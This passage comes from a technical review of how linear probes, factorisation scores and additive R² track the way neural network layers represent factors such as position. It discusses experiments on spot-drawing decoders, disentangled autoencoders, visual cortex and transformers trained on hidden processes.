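A layer can thus have perfect probe and factorisation scores while storing every position as an unrelated entry. Unless the experimenter uses the stricter covariance convention, the tools that detect this are additive R² and tests on withheld combinations.

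The disentanglement score D from the DCI family would also distinguish A from B. If importance is measured by the size of the probe weights, D is 1 for A and about 0.15 for B, where almost every unit matters for both coordinates. But rotating code A would also lower D, so a low D doesn't show that a code is a lookup table.

Random labels can also expose it if each combination gets its own random number. A probe trained on all the combinations can match any 784 numbers exactly from code B, and can do the same from code C if it is trained without a penalty. From code A, it can match only sums of a column value and a row value, so its expected R² is 54/783, or about 0.07. The earlier control with scrambled column numbers doesn't work here, because a probe can fit the scrambled numbers perfectly from all three codes.

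Another control randomly reassigns the position labels, so the activations for (5, 20) might now be labelled (11, 3). Code B is a lookup table whose entries are all equally far apart, so none of its scores change. The principal-component score of code A falls from 1 to roughly two-thirds. If a layer's factorisation score is just as high after this shuffle, the score is not evidence of how the layer arranges the two coordinates.

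Additive R² also has a limit, which matters most near the output of a network that draws. Code C is the correct answer to the drawing task, even for positions withheld from training, but it scores only 0.22 because a spot's brightness is the product of a column profile and a row profile, not their sum. The score also depends on the spot's size. Doubling the standard deviation to two pixels raises m to 0.25 and additive R² to 0.40, although the position is the same. A network that starts with code A and draws every spot perfectly must therefore lose most of its additive R² along the way. Only its pictures for withheld positions can show whether it has learned to combine the coordinates or has memorised the training set.

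## A decoder given separated inputs: what happens layer by layer

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Compositional Generalization Requires More Than Disentangled Representations*, an earlier title of their spot-drawing paper. Their networks learned to draw the training spots but drew withheld ones badly, and both probe scores and factorisation scores fell from layer to layer. Liang and colleagues concluded that later layers mix the two coordinates again, and that a network must keep them apart all the way to the picture to handle new positions. The scores show that the layers change how they carry x and y, but are much weaker evidence that this change causes the bad pictures.

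### The task and the networks

Each network receives a position (x, y) and must produce a 28 by 28 greyscale picture of one blurred spot centred there. In the main experiments, the training spots surround the middle of the picture but never fall inside it. Other experiments leave out a corner instead, which is a harder test because training spots border a corner on only two sides. In both cases, the training spots cover every column and every row.

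Liang and colleagues mostly compared two input codes:

- **The bump code** has 28 units for each coordinate, 56 in all. Activity peaks at the unit for the spot's column (or row) and falls off on either side.
- **The ramp code**, which they also call rate-based, has a single number for each coordinate.

They report that one-hot codes (code A in the previous section) and positional codes failed as well. All of these codes carry x and y in separate units.

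The ramp code leaves the network with more work. To respond only when the spot is in column 10, for example, a network that receives the column number x could compute

max(0, x − 9) − 2 max(0, x − 10) + max(0, x − 11)

which is 1 in column 10 and 0 in every other column. This takes one layer of ReLU units and another layer to add them up. The bump code supplies similar responses ready-made.

The convolutional decoder has four transposed convolutional layers, which enlarge the feature maps from 7 by 7 to 28 by 28. It has 64 channels in each hidden layer and about 315,000 parameters. The fully connected decoder has three layers, with 256 units in each hidden layer and about 272,000 parameters. Liang and colleagues also trained deeper and shallower versions of both.

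### How the curves fall

At each layer, Liang and colleagues fitted linear probes for x and y, computed the Jacobian-based score, and mapped the volume, a measure of how much the layer stretches or shrinks a small patch of positions. They published the results as curves, without a table of values.

Probe R² and the Jacobian-based score both fell with depth, whichever code the network received. In shallow networks, factorisation fell more sharply with the ramp code, possibly because these networks have to turn two numbers into an image in very few layers. Factorisation fell more smoothly in fully connected networks than in convolutional ones, but it fell further.

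The two kinds of decoder distorted the volume maps in opposite ways in the withheld region. Liang and colleagues mention this difference but expect their conclusions to hold for both. Both kinds fail, so the direction of the distortion can't be the cause of the failure.

### Several spots instead of one

For a withheld position, the networks often draw several spots at once, lined up with the correct column or the correct row. Liang and colleagues explain this as a superposition of memorised training pictures. In a network with the bump code, the output for a withheld position is roughly the sum of two other outputs:

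D(x, y) ≈ D(x, ȳ) + D(x̄, y)

Here D is the decoder, and x̄ and ȳ are the average input codes over the training set. With the bump code, ȳ is activity spread across the row units, so D(x, ȳ) is the network's response to "column x, no particular row". With the ramp code, ȳ would be a single number, usually a position near the middle of the picture, so D(x, ȳ) would be the response to column x at that particular row.

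They also measured how much the pictures drawn for withheld positions overlap with those drawn for training positions. The overlaps followed a simple rule:

K = κₓ + κᵧ − κₓκᵧ

where κₓ is 1 if the two spots share a column and 0 otherwise, and κᵧ does the same for rows. K is therefore 1 if the spots share a column or a row. If the network had drawn a single spot in the right place, its picture would overlap only with pictures of spots that are close by in both directions.

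The position (20, 20) lies inside the withheld block from the previous section, which covers columns 15 to 26 of rows 15 to 26. Of the 640 training spots, 16 share its column and 16 share its row. An equal mixture of those 32 pictures would be a faint cross with its centre missing, because no training spot lies inside the block. The networks produce a few distinct spots instead, so they probably give some of the 32 pictures much more weight than others.

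By the formula above, a wrong picture is close to a column part plus a row part, so the wrong pictures may have a higher additive R² than the correct ones, which score only 0.22 (the value for code C).

### Two remedies

Liang and colleagues found two ways to improve the pictures at withheld positions. Both lead the network to form a separate picture-sized pattern for each coordinate.

#### Low-rank embeddings

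One remedy changes the architecture. Each of the 28 columns and 28 rows gets its own 28 by 28 matrix of learned values, called an embedding, and later layers turn the embeddings for x and y into a picture. Each matrix is a sum of simple patterns,

W = Σₙ λₙ vₙuₙᵀ

where vₙ is a list of weights for the rows of the picture, uₙ is a list of weights for its columns, and λₙ is the pattern's strength. An entropy penalty pushes the network to rely on only a few of these patterns, which keeps the rank of the matrix low. A variance penalty discourages the entries within each vₙ and uₙ from differing.

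Without the penalties, the embedding for a column breaks down where it crosses the withheld region. With them, it becomes a band that runs across the whole picture. Liang and colleagues compared the penalties over many training runs:

| Penalty | Error on training positions | Error on withheld positions |
|---|---|---|
| None | lowest | highest |
| Entropy only | not singled out | slightly better |
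| Variance only | higher | much better |
| Both | low | lowest |

The difference between the two penalties makes sense because a stripe with a gap still has rank 1. It is the product of a column profile and a list of row weights that are 1 outside the gap and 0 inside it. Low rank alone therefore can't remove the gap, but the variance penalty can, because it favours equal row weights.

#### Training on stripes

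For the other remedy, Liang and colleagues added pictures of single stripes to the training data, a vertical one for each column and a horizontal one for each row. For a vertical stripe, the network receives the column as usual and −1 in place of the row.

A network trained only on stripes generates a plus sign at withheld positions. The arms cross in the right place, even though no training image specified both coordinates. If the training set also includes some spots from outside the withheld region, the network generates a spot instead. In these networks, units in early layers tend to respond along stripes, while units in later layers respond to small areas.

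The stripes also greatly reduce the data needed. Liang and colleagues counted how many pictures, each N pixels wide, a network needed to place the spot correctly 90 per cent of the time. With spots alone, the number grew roughly as N³. With stripes, it was about 7N spots plus 2N stripes, or 252 pictures when N is 28. Doubling the width would therefore require about eight times as much data without stripes and twice as much with them.

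The cubic growth can't continue indefinitely if spots sit only on whole pixels, because there are only N² such positions. The accuracy measure is also lenient. It uses only the location of the strongest pixel, so a plus sign counts as correct if its arms cross in the right place.

### Does the mixing cause the failure?

The task doesn't force either score to fall. As the previous section showed, a perfectly drawn spot scores 1 on both tools away from the edges. A decoder can also get from the bump code to an approximate spot in one step. Let aᵢ be the activity of the unit for column i and bⱼ the activity of the unit for row j, both with a peak of 1, and set

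pixel (i, j) = max(0, aᵢ + bⱼ − 1)

If the input bumps and the spot both have a standard deviation of one pixel, this rule gives exactly the right brightness along the spot's row and column. The pixels diagonally next to the spot's centre are too dim, at 0.21 instead of 0.37. The rule works equally well at withheld positions, and away from the edges both scores stay at 1.

A slightly different decoder would fail at the withheld positions without any drop in its scores on the training positions. Suppose it follows the same rule but always leaves the 36 pixels in rows and columns 18 to 23 black. With the 12 by 12 block withheld, no training spot lights any of these pixels to more than 0.04 per cent of full brightness, so the training error hardly changes. But a spot at (20, 20) is almost invisible. If the experimenter includes withheld positions in the measurements, the probe score at the output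 will fall, but only because those pictures are nearly blank.

Real networks draw extra spots instead of a blank, but their training data has the same gap. In the fully connected decoder, each output pixel has its own weights, and pixels deep inside the withheld region are dark in every training picture, so nothing in training teaches those weights to light them. The convolutional decoder shares weights between locations in its later layers, but it needs separate weights for each cell when it expands a single input point into a 7 by 7 map. The weights for cells in the withheld region could therefore go untrained too.

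Both remedies fill this gap. A stripe in column 20 lights pixels inside the withheld block, and the variance penalty extends each column's band across it. Their success therefore fits Liang and colleagues' account, in which the network needs separate patterns for x and y in picture space, but it also fits the simpler explanation that some weights never received useful training.

Another of their experiments produced a similar failure with only one factor. They trained a convolutional network to draw a handwritten 4 at different angles, giving it the sine and cosine of each angle, but left out angles between 160 and 200 degrees. For the missing angles, the network drew what looked like a blend of the pictures at 160 and 200 degrees. Two-dimensional maps of the layers' activations stayed smooth, although such maps can hide distortions. Liang and colleagues attribute this failure to memorisation,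 as they do with the spots. Since angle was the only factor here, memorisation doesn't require one factor to become entangled with another.

#### The missing comparison

If lost factorisation causes the failure, the scores should stay higher in networks that draw the withheld spots correctly. Liang and colleagues show volume plots for their repaired networks but not probe or factorisation curves. The plots are smoother than those of the failing networks, including in the withheld region. Smoothness at the output is almost guaranteed, because correct pictures of the same spot have the same volume everywhere away from the edges, so only the earlier layers could provide independent evidence.

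The network with picture-sized embeddings would be a good test case because Liang and colleagues trained the same architecture with and without penalties. An experimenter could plot both scores for each version, separately for training and withheld positions. If the curves fell equally in both versions, loss of factorisation would be a poor explanation of the failure. If they fell only in the version without penalties, that explanation would be more plausible, although the penalties could still have improved the pictures another way.

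Reversible steps can lower both scores, so the falling curves also don't show that the layers became entangled under Liang and colleagues' own general definition. Showing that would require evidence that different positions had become indistinguishable, such as even a flexible probe no longer being able to tell them apart.

### Earlier experiments with separated codes

Earlier experiments had found much the same failure, so it is less surprising than its explanation. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) trained autoencoders on dSprites and 3dshapes with some combinations of factors missing. They also trained a decoder without an encoder, giving it the true factor values, much as Liang and colleagues later did.

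All the models could draw the missing images when only one narrow combination of every factor was left out of training. For dSprites, this was one of 243 coarse combinations of shape, size, rotation and position. They all failed when a whole range was missing, such as all squares in the right half of the picture. The decoder given the true factor values had a better likelihood score than the autoencoders, but it still couldn't draw the missing squares. More entangled models tended to put a blob in the right place, while more disentangled ones drew a familiar shape there instead.

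Montero and colleagues concluded that the models succeeded in the easy condition by interpolating between similar training pictures. The missing squares also make up about one in six of all the combinations, whereas the easy condition withholds only one in 243.

#### Probes before and after the bottleneck

In *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022) tested the code with linear readouts instead of judging a decoder's pictures. They trained autoencoders on 10 per cent of the combinations in dSprites or MPI3D-Real, then fitted ridge and logistic regressions using as few as 100 labelled pictures and scored these regressions on the unseen combinations. They tested the bottleneck, where the training objective encourages disentanglement, and layers before and after it.

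In the β-VAEs, increasing β, the strength of the penalty meant to encourage disentanglement, worsened performance on unseen combinations of factors. The factors were best read from layers other than the bottleneck. With β at 0, the layer before the bottleneck was better for regression and the layer after it was better for classification. None of the four disentanglement scores tested, including MIG and the DCI score, correlated positively with performance on unseen combinations of the dSprites factors.

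A larger β also reduces how much information passes through the bottleneck, so the poorer results don't necessarily mean that disentanglement is harmful. The choice of readout can also affect the results. In a β-VAE that Mahon and colleagues trained on 3dshapes, a small neural network identified both properties of a withheld combination 14.75 per cent of the time after correction for chance, while a linear classifier scored 0. Xu and colleagues, however, repeated their tests with boosted decision trees, which are nonlinear, and report consistent results.

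They also trained autoencoders that pass a message of discrete symbols through the bottleneck. As they had expected, a linear readout did badly on the message itself, but it did well on the layer that decodes the message. With few labels, this layer consistently gave better results on dSprites than any layer of the other models. A score at the bottleneck can therefore miss structure that is easy to read from a later layer.

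#### Factors that affect the same pixels

*Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) followed up the 2021 experiments by examining the codes as well as the decoder's pictures. This answers the objection that the earlier study judged only the pictures. The typical models had disentanglement scores above 0.95, but their encoders often misplaced withheld combinations, shifting them towards combinations from training. Networks with no decoder, trained to output the true factor values, made similar errors, so mixing inside a decoder can't explain every failure on unseen combinations.

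One of their experiments closely resembles the spot task. Each picture contained a single circle, and the training set left out circles in the middle. The model represented the withheld circles correctly. It used a spatial broadcast decoder, which gives every location in the picture a copy of the code along with that location's coordinates. Such a decoder applies the same weights everywhere, so it has no separate weights for the middle that could go untrained.

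Montero and colleagues then trained a model on triangles and squares, withholding only the squares in the middle of the image. The model misplaced the withheld squares in its code and drew them incorrectly, even though it had seen triangles there. Untrained pixels therefore can't explain every failure either.

They suggest that what matters is whether the factors interact, meaning they jointly determine the same pixels. Shape and position interact, but the colours of a floor and a wall don't. Their models failed on withheld combinations of shape with position or colour, but succeeded on unseen pairings of floor and wall colours in 3dshapes and of object shape and background colour in MPI3D.

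The comparison in 3dshapes isn't perfectly matched, because the colour test withheld roughly one combination in 16 and the test of shape and object colour withheld about one in eight. In MPI3D the proportions were more similar, so the amount withheld is unlikely to be the whole explanation. By this definition, a spot's column and row interact, because the brightness of any pixel depends on both.

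*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) trained models on pictures in which two factors were so strongly correlated that some combinations never appeared. The best models still encoded unseen combinations sensibly and decoded them correctly. In one example, the unseen picture paired the smallest object size with the largest viewing angle, and changing the other factors gave the expected pictures.

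Later research has turned to other architectures. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) applies similar tests to Slot Attention, a model that divides a picture among several separate codes. One test withholds half of the colours for one shape in 3dshapes. The tests follow up an earlier suggestion that disentangled models fail because they don't divide pictures into parts. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the relationship between disentanglement and compositional generalisation as "unclear", and concentrates on interacting factors as the hard case.

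## Reading trends across depth in other networks

Probe scores fell with depth in the spot-drawing decoders but rose with depth in Alain and Bengio's image classifiers. Opposite trends are unsurprising because the networks do different tasks, but how the experimenter measured the layers can also make a curve rise or fall.

### Making layers comparable

An experimenter should use the same inputs and the same split into fitting and test data at every layer, because R² depends on how much the factor varies in the test inputs.

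Width is harder to equalise, and both tools tend to favour wide layers. One remedy is to take the same number of randomly chosen units from every layer, as Alain and Bengio did, but repeat the draw several times and average the results. Another is to multiply each layer's activations by a random matrix that reduces them to, say, 400 numbers. This uses every unit and roughly preserves angles, but adds some noise, so two perpendicular directions end up with an average absolute cosine of about 0.04 instead of 0. With either remedy, the narrowest layer limits how many numbers the experimenter can keep from each layer.

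Transformers avoid part of this problem because each block adds its output to a vector of fixed width, the residual stream. The experimenter can also apply the same projection at every block to test whether a factor keeps the same directions through the network. Refitting the projection at each block tests only whether the factor has its own directions at that block.

Layers of equal width can still have different baselines, so each layer needs its own untrained score and shuffled-label control. Suppose a trained network's score falls from 0.9 to 0.8 between two layers, while the untrained network's score falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Training has preserved most of the structure that the architecture would otherwise have destroyed, although the trained curve alone shows only a decline.

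Training a network several times with different random seeds shows how much a trend depends on chance. The experimenter should compare layers within each run, because differences between runs can hide a consistent change. For example, five runs might score 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 at one layer, and each might score 0.03 less at the next. The error bars around the two averages would overlap almost completely, even though the score fell in every run.

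### Four patterns and what to test next

A probe score and a factorisation score together give four patterns. "High" and "low" here are relative to untrained copies of the same layer.

| Probe | Factorisation | Possible explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The factors have separate linear codes, or the layer is a lookup table | Additive R² and withheld combinations |
| High | Low | The factors' directions lean together but stay readable, or the probe is memorising or reading a correlated factor | Scrambled factor values and balanced inputs, then a probe with few examples or added noise |
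| Low | High | The factor has a curved code in its own directions, or the layer has lost it | The size of the factor's effect on the activations, then a sine–cosine or small nonlinear probe |
| Low | Low | The layer mixes the factors in a way that later layers could undo, or it has merged different combinations | A small nonlinear probe with its own scrambled control |

A network may have two high scores without any special arrangement. *Orthogonal neural representations support perceptual judgments of natural stimuli* (2025) points out that if neurons' tuning for one feature is independent of their tuning for another, changes in the two features should move the population's response in perpendicular directions.

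A probe can also score highly for one factor when another factor dominates the responses. *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category* reports recordings from human visual cortex during viewing of images that dissociated an object's shape from its category. Linear decoders could reliably identify the category even in data sets where the responses were entirely shape-based.

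A low probe score with high factorisation can mean that the layer has lost the factor, because the Jacobian-based score is high in that case too. Checking whether the factor still changes the activations tests this. If it does, a curved code is the more likely explanation, and the right nonlinear readout should recover the factor.

A layer can score low on both measures and still contain all the information about a factor. The layer with units x·y and y, for example, determines x exactly. With columns (x) and rows (y) numbered 1 to 32, a linear probe for x has an R² of 0.76. The principal-components version of the factorisation score is only 0.004, because a larger row number also raises the first unit.

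### Image classifiers and visual cortex

Position can be hard to read at the input and become easier to read in later layers, even in a classifier, where the object's name doesn't depend on where it is. A linear probe for the column had an R² of 1 on the clean 32 by 32 picture of a one-pixel spot with brightness 1. If we add independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every pixel, the best possible R² falls to 0.09, because a weighted sum adds up the noise from all 1,024 pixels. The spot is still easily the brightest pixel, so if the next layer subtracts 0.5 from each pixel and applies ReLU, it removes nearly all the background, and R² rises to 0.96.

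Similarly, in macaque visual cortex, position, size and pose are all more readable in IT than in V4 when monkeys view objects on cluttered backgrounds. The evidence comes from linear classifiers and regressions fitted to responses to 5,760 images of 64 objects, using an equal number of recording sites (126) from each area. A neural network trained to categorise objects showed the same trend, and its top hidden layer gave the best readout on every task. The rise in factorisation from V4 to IT therefore accompanies a rise in readability, even for properties that don't define an object's category.

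*The spatiotemporal neural dynamics of object location representations in the human brain* also reports that object location emerges in networks trained to categorise objects rather than locate them.

Other measures can show a different trend. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* also covers the human visual cortex, and compares regions by which pairs of images produce similar responses. From V1 to the front of the ventral temporal cortex, shape information fell from 18 to 10 per cent on this measure, while category information rose from −6 to 40 per cent. The measure depends on how strongly a property influences the overall pattern of similarities. A decoder could still decode shape accurately while category came to dominate that pattern, so this result doesn't contradict a rising probe curve.

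A factor's format also doesn't have to change steadily. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* reports that orientation was decodable throughout the macaque pathway. The information was spread widely across V1 and V2, concentrated in clusters in V3 and V4, and spread out again in IT. The paper proposes that different stages may use orientation for different computations.

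#### What training strengthens and suppresses

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) separated the effects of training and architecture. They made pictures that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, trained image classifiers to name one of these features, and fitted linear classifiers to the upper layers to predict each of the three. Each task used seven classes, so chance accuracy was 14.3 per cent.

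All three features were readable well above chance before any training. Colour was the easiest to read, then shape, then texture. In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, readability fell through the fully connected layers near the output, even with random weights. Part of that fall may be due to how narrow these layers are. The last convolutional stage of AlexNet has 9,216 activations, but Hermann and Lampinen narrowed the next two layers to 29 units each. They leave the effect of width to future work.

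Training raised the score of the feature the network had to name, unless that score was already at its ceiling. The other two features became less readable than in the untrained network but stayed above chance, and their scores again fell from layer to layer. In this case, then, the architecture alone makes an irrelevant feature's score fall with depth, and training lowers it at every layer.

The network could also suppress a useful feature. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour was far more readable after training, and in two of AlexNet's layers shape was less readable than before. When shape and texture both predicted it, shape was more readable. The features ranked in the same order in the untrained networks, so the probe curve of an untrained network may help predict which of several redundant features it will use once trained.

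Another experiment varied the difficulty of the features, using inputs of 32 binary digits. The easy feature came from a weighted sum of the first 16 digits. The hard feature came from the other 16 and required an exclusive-or, which no single weighted sum can compute. The network relied more on the easy feature even when the easy feature matched the label only 80 per cent of the time and the hard feature matched it 90 per cent of the time.

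Probes on the last hidden layer recovered the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. Nonlinear decoders did little better, so the low linear score was not just due to the feature being encoded nonlinearly. But probes could read a single input digit with about 80 per cent accuracy, even from a group of digits that was irrelevant to the label. The layer had kept some of the information needed to compute the hard feature without computing the feature itself.

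### Networks trained on many tasks

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, started from a deliberately tangled input layer that encoded five continuous variables, with only about 4 per cent of its units responding to any one stimulus. The participation ratio was 5 for the variables themselves and about 190 for this layer. A linear readout fitted to half of the variables' range worked on that half but did much worse on the other.

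They then trained a feedforward network on this input to perform several yes-or-no tasks at once. Each task divided the five-dimensional space of variables with a random flat boundary. They scored the layer before the output by fitting a linear classifier or regression on half of the space and testing it on the other half. The regression is the stricter test, since small distortions can make a predicted value less accurate without moving a point across a boundary. In a perfectly abstract representation, a classifier or regression fitted on one half would do as well on the other half as one fitted on the whole space.

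With a single task, the layer's activations collapsed onto one line. This is sensible because the network only has to determine which side of one boundary a stimulus is on. If the layer carries only a weighted sum of five independent variables with equal variance, their probe R² values add up to 1 and average 0.2, and all five variables move the activations in the same or opposite directions. The average probe R² and the factorisation scores would both drop sharply, even though the network does its task well.

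With two tasks, the layer mostly represented a plane. Once there were at least as many tasks as variables, it represented all five variables in a form that generalised to the new half. Five different weighted sums are enough to solve for five variables, which explains why the number of tasks matters but doesn't fully explain the result, because each yes-or-no task requires only the sign of its sum, whereas the regression recovered graded values.

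The flat boundaries also favour a linear code. Johnston and Fusi found that the effect depends on how curved the boundaries are, but persists when most of the tasks are mostly unrelated to the five variables. They report that abstraction also emerges in earlier layers. A network that starts from a tangled code can therefore become more factorised with depth, provided its outputs together depend on all the factors.

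### A transformer that has to discover the factors

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, asked whether a network would separate factors that its inputs never show separately. They generated sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. Three move at random among three states and emit one of three symbols. In the main experiment, each of these three stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and emits that state's own symbol with probability 0.6. The other two emit one of four symbols and follow rules from quantum mechanics.

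At each step, a single token represented the combination of all five symbols. There are 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations, so the transformer received a sequence of arbitrary numbers from 0 to 431, plus a start marker. It was trained only to predict the next token.

#### Two ways to hold five beliefs

The best possible predictor uses the past to maintain a belief about each process. For a process with three states, this belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it has two dimensions. The belief about each quantum process also has two dimensions. A factored representation gives each of the five processes its own plane, so it needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. A joint representation tracks every combination of hidden states, so it needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions.

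A smaller case shows the difference. Let p be the probability that one two-state process is in its first state, and q the same for another process. The factored representation is (p, q). The joint representation lists the four combinations:

(pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q, (1 − p)(1 − q))

Adding the first two entries gives p, and adding the first and third gives q, so a linear probe can read both beliefs perfectly from either representation. Shai and colleagues fitted linear regressions from the last block's activations to all five beliefs and recovered them accurately, but they recognised that this does not show how the network arranges them.

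#### Finding each factor's subspace

Their main method, called vary-one, has three steps for each process:

1. Hold the symbol sequences of the other four processes fixed and run the transformer on many sequences of the chosen one.
2. Subtract the average activation within each fixed setting, which removes the effect of the other four.
3. Pool the results over many settings and find the principal components. The top ones span the process's candidate subspace.

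They then compared the subspaces in two ways. The dimension test adds up the number of components needed to capture 95 per cent of the variance in each of the five processes, and compares the total with the number needed for all the data together. If the total is larger, some processes share directions.

In the two-process example, with p and q independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the factored representation needs one dimension for each process, or two in all. In the joint representation, the effect of changing p depends on q, so each process needs two dimensions. Together they need only three, because they share the direction that carries the interaction. Unlike the principal-components version of Lindsey and Issa's score, vary-one pools the changes without first averaging over the other factors, so it can detect this overlap.

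The overlap test compares subspaces in pairs:

overlap = (1/d) Σ cos²θᵢ

where d is the dimension of the smaller subspace and the θᵢ are the principal angles, which measure how closely the two subspaces' best-matched directions line up. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other.

Each test can miss something that the other detects. If the experimenter keeps only the top component for each process in the joint example, the overlap is 0 because the shared direction is the second component, but the dimension test still reveals the sharing. The dimension test can miss partial alignment between directions. Two one-dimensional factors with equal variance count as two dimensions at the 95 per cent threshold whenever the angle between them is more than about 26 degrees. At 45 degrees, for example, they still count as two dimensions even though their overlap is 0.5.

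Vary-one requires processes that the experimenter can change independently. For processes that influence one another, Shai and colleagues describe a second method. It fits one regression from the activations to all the beliefs and defines each process's subspace as the span of its regression weights. These weights give the directions used to read a belief from the activations, which can differ from the directions in which the activations move when the belief changes.

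#### What changes during training

The main transformer had four blocks and a 120-dimensional residual stream. Before training, its activations needed about 100 dimensions to hold 95 per cent of the variance. Early in training, the count dropped below the 10 dimensions that a factored representation needs, then rose and settled at 11. A joint representation would have needed 135.

Shai and colleagues repeated the experiment with a width of 480, because a stream of 120 numbers can't hold all 242 joint dimensions and this lack of room might have caused the low count. They found much the same result, and longer sequences made no meaningful difference either.

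After training, the vary-one counts added up to 14, against 12 for all the data together, so the subspaces were nearly but not completely separate. Overlaps between all ten pairs of processes also fell markedly, but only within each process's first two components, which captured most of the belief about the process. Shai and colleagues compared the overlaps with the range from many randomly initialised transformers. This baseline is important because the subspaces in those untrained transformers overlapped substantially, whereas two planes chosen at random in 120 dimensions would have an average overlap of only about 0.02.

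#### Two points on a depth curve

Factoring began at the token embedding, the table that converts each token into a vector before the first block. After training, this table used about 12 dimensions, the number needed to give each process separate directions for its symbols: two for each three-symbol process and three for each four-symbol one. The table had no such structure before training.

Shai and colleagues measured the subspaces after the last block, so their results cover the two ends of the network but not the layers between them. The embedding represents the current symbols, while the last block represents beliefs about hidden states, based on the whole sequence so far. A change from 12 dimensions to 11 therefore doesn't mean that the transformer compressed one fixed set of factors.

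#### When the processes are no longer independent

In a second experiment, the processes formed a chain in which each process's symbol selected the rules that the next one followed. Their states were now correlated, but an observer who had seen the tokens still gained nothing by tracking combinations of states. The transformer again used about 10 dimensions, and regressions recovered all five beliefs.

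A third experiment replaced the true token with a random one with probability ε. An observer who sees an unlikely symbol from one process then has reason to suspect that the whole token is noise, and should give less weight to the symbols from the other four. This links the observer's beliefs about the five processes, so five separate planes can't hold all the information needed for the best prediction.

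At every noise level up to ε = 0.5, the transformer's representation first contracted to about 10 dimensions, within hundreds of training steps. It stayed near 10 at low noise, but with more noise it slowly gained dimensions as training continued and the transformer's predictions improved. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias towards factored representations, even when this makes their predictions somewhat less accurate.

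The early factored stage could also reflect the order in which networks learn. Separate beliefs capture most of the predictable structure, and the links between them offer smaller gains, so a network that learns the largest regularities first would start with a factored representation even without a separate preference for factoring. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) lists learning order in its title as an influence on representations. The dimension counts alone can't distinguish this explanation from a preference for factoring.

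The results carried over only partly to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. A simple recurrent network with 32 units closely matched the transformer, but one with 64 units used about 16 dimensions. A network with 256 units was wide enough for the joint representation but still stayed closer to the factored one.

### Pretrained language models

Nobody has a complete list of the factors in a pretrained language model. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, looked for subspaces without using such a list. Their method rotates a layer's activations, splits the result into blocks of coordinates, and adjusts the rotation until each activation vector has close neighbours within every block. The idea is that points cluster in a block holding one variable, such as the previous token, because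 it contains few distinct values, while a block that combines parts of two variables contains many more combinations, which spread the points out.

They tested the result on GPT-2 Small at points where earlier research had identified what the model computes. They replaced the contents of one subspace with its contents from another input that differed in a known variable, and measured the effect. If one subspace holds the variable, nearly all of the effect should come from it. A score of 0 means the effect is spread evenly across subspaces, and scores approach 1 as it becomes concentrated in one. Their subspaces averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the strongest alternative and 0.21 for a random rotation, though the strongest alternative did better on some individual tests.

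This result shows that much of a variable's influence fits within one block. It can't show that the model's own variables have perpendicular directions, because a rotation makes the subspaces perpendicular by construction. Huang and Hahn suggest following subspaces across layers through the model's weights, which could trace a factor through a network without labels for it. Such a trace should include the last layer, where Guo and colleagues saw the trend in additive structure reverse.

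### What the output requires

An image encoder starts from pixels, where clutter can hide a factor from a linear probe, so its later layers can make the factor more readable. A decoder that receives x and y directly can't make them any more readable, and it must output pixels. A classifier is an intermediate case because its middle layers may separate position from identity, but its last layer can discard position if the label doesn't depend on it.

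For a next-token predictor, the result depends on whether the experimenter measures before or after the softmax. If the hidden processes emit their symbols independently given the past, the probability of a token is the product of five symbol probabilities, one for each process, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The transformer's logits, the scores it passes to the softmax, can therefore be perfectly additive. The softmax turns these sums into products, so the output probabilities are no longer additive.

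The two-process example shows the size of this drop when one process emits its first symbol with probability p and the other with probability q. The logarithms of the four token probabilities have an additive R² of 1. The probabilities themselves, which form the joint list above, have an additive R² of 0.86 when p and q are uniformly distributed. The drop from logarithms to probabilities occurs in any network that predicts correctly.

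The experimenter can often calculate such a value before training by applying the same score to the correct outputs. For the blurred spot, that gives an additive R² of 0.22. For a single yes-or-no task that depends equally on x and y, a unit carrying x + y is enough, and a probe on it has an R² of 0.5 for each coordinate. If a curve ends near the calculated value, the final fall needs no further explanation. If it drops well below that value several layers earlier, the task alone doesn't explain the drop, and the experimenter can look for the step that caused it.
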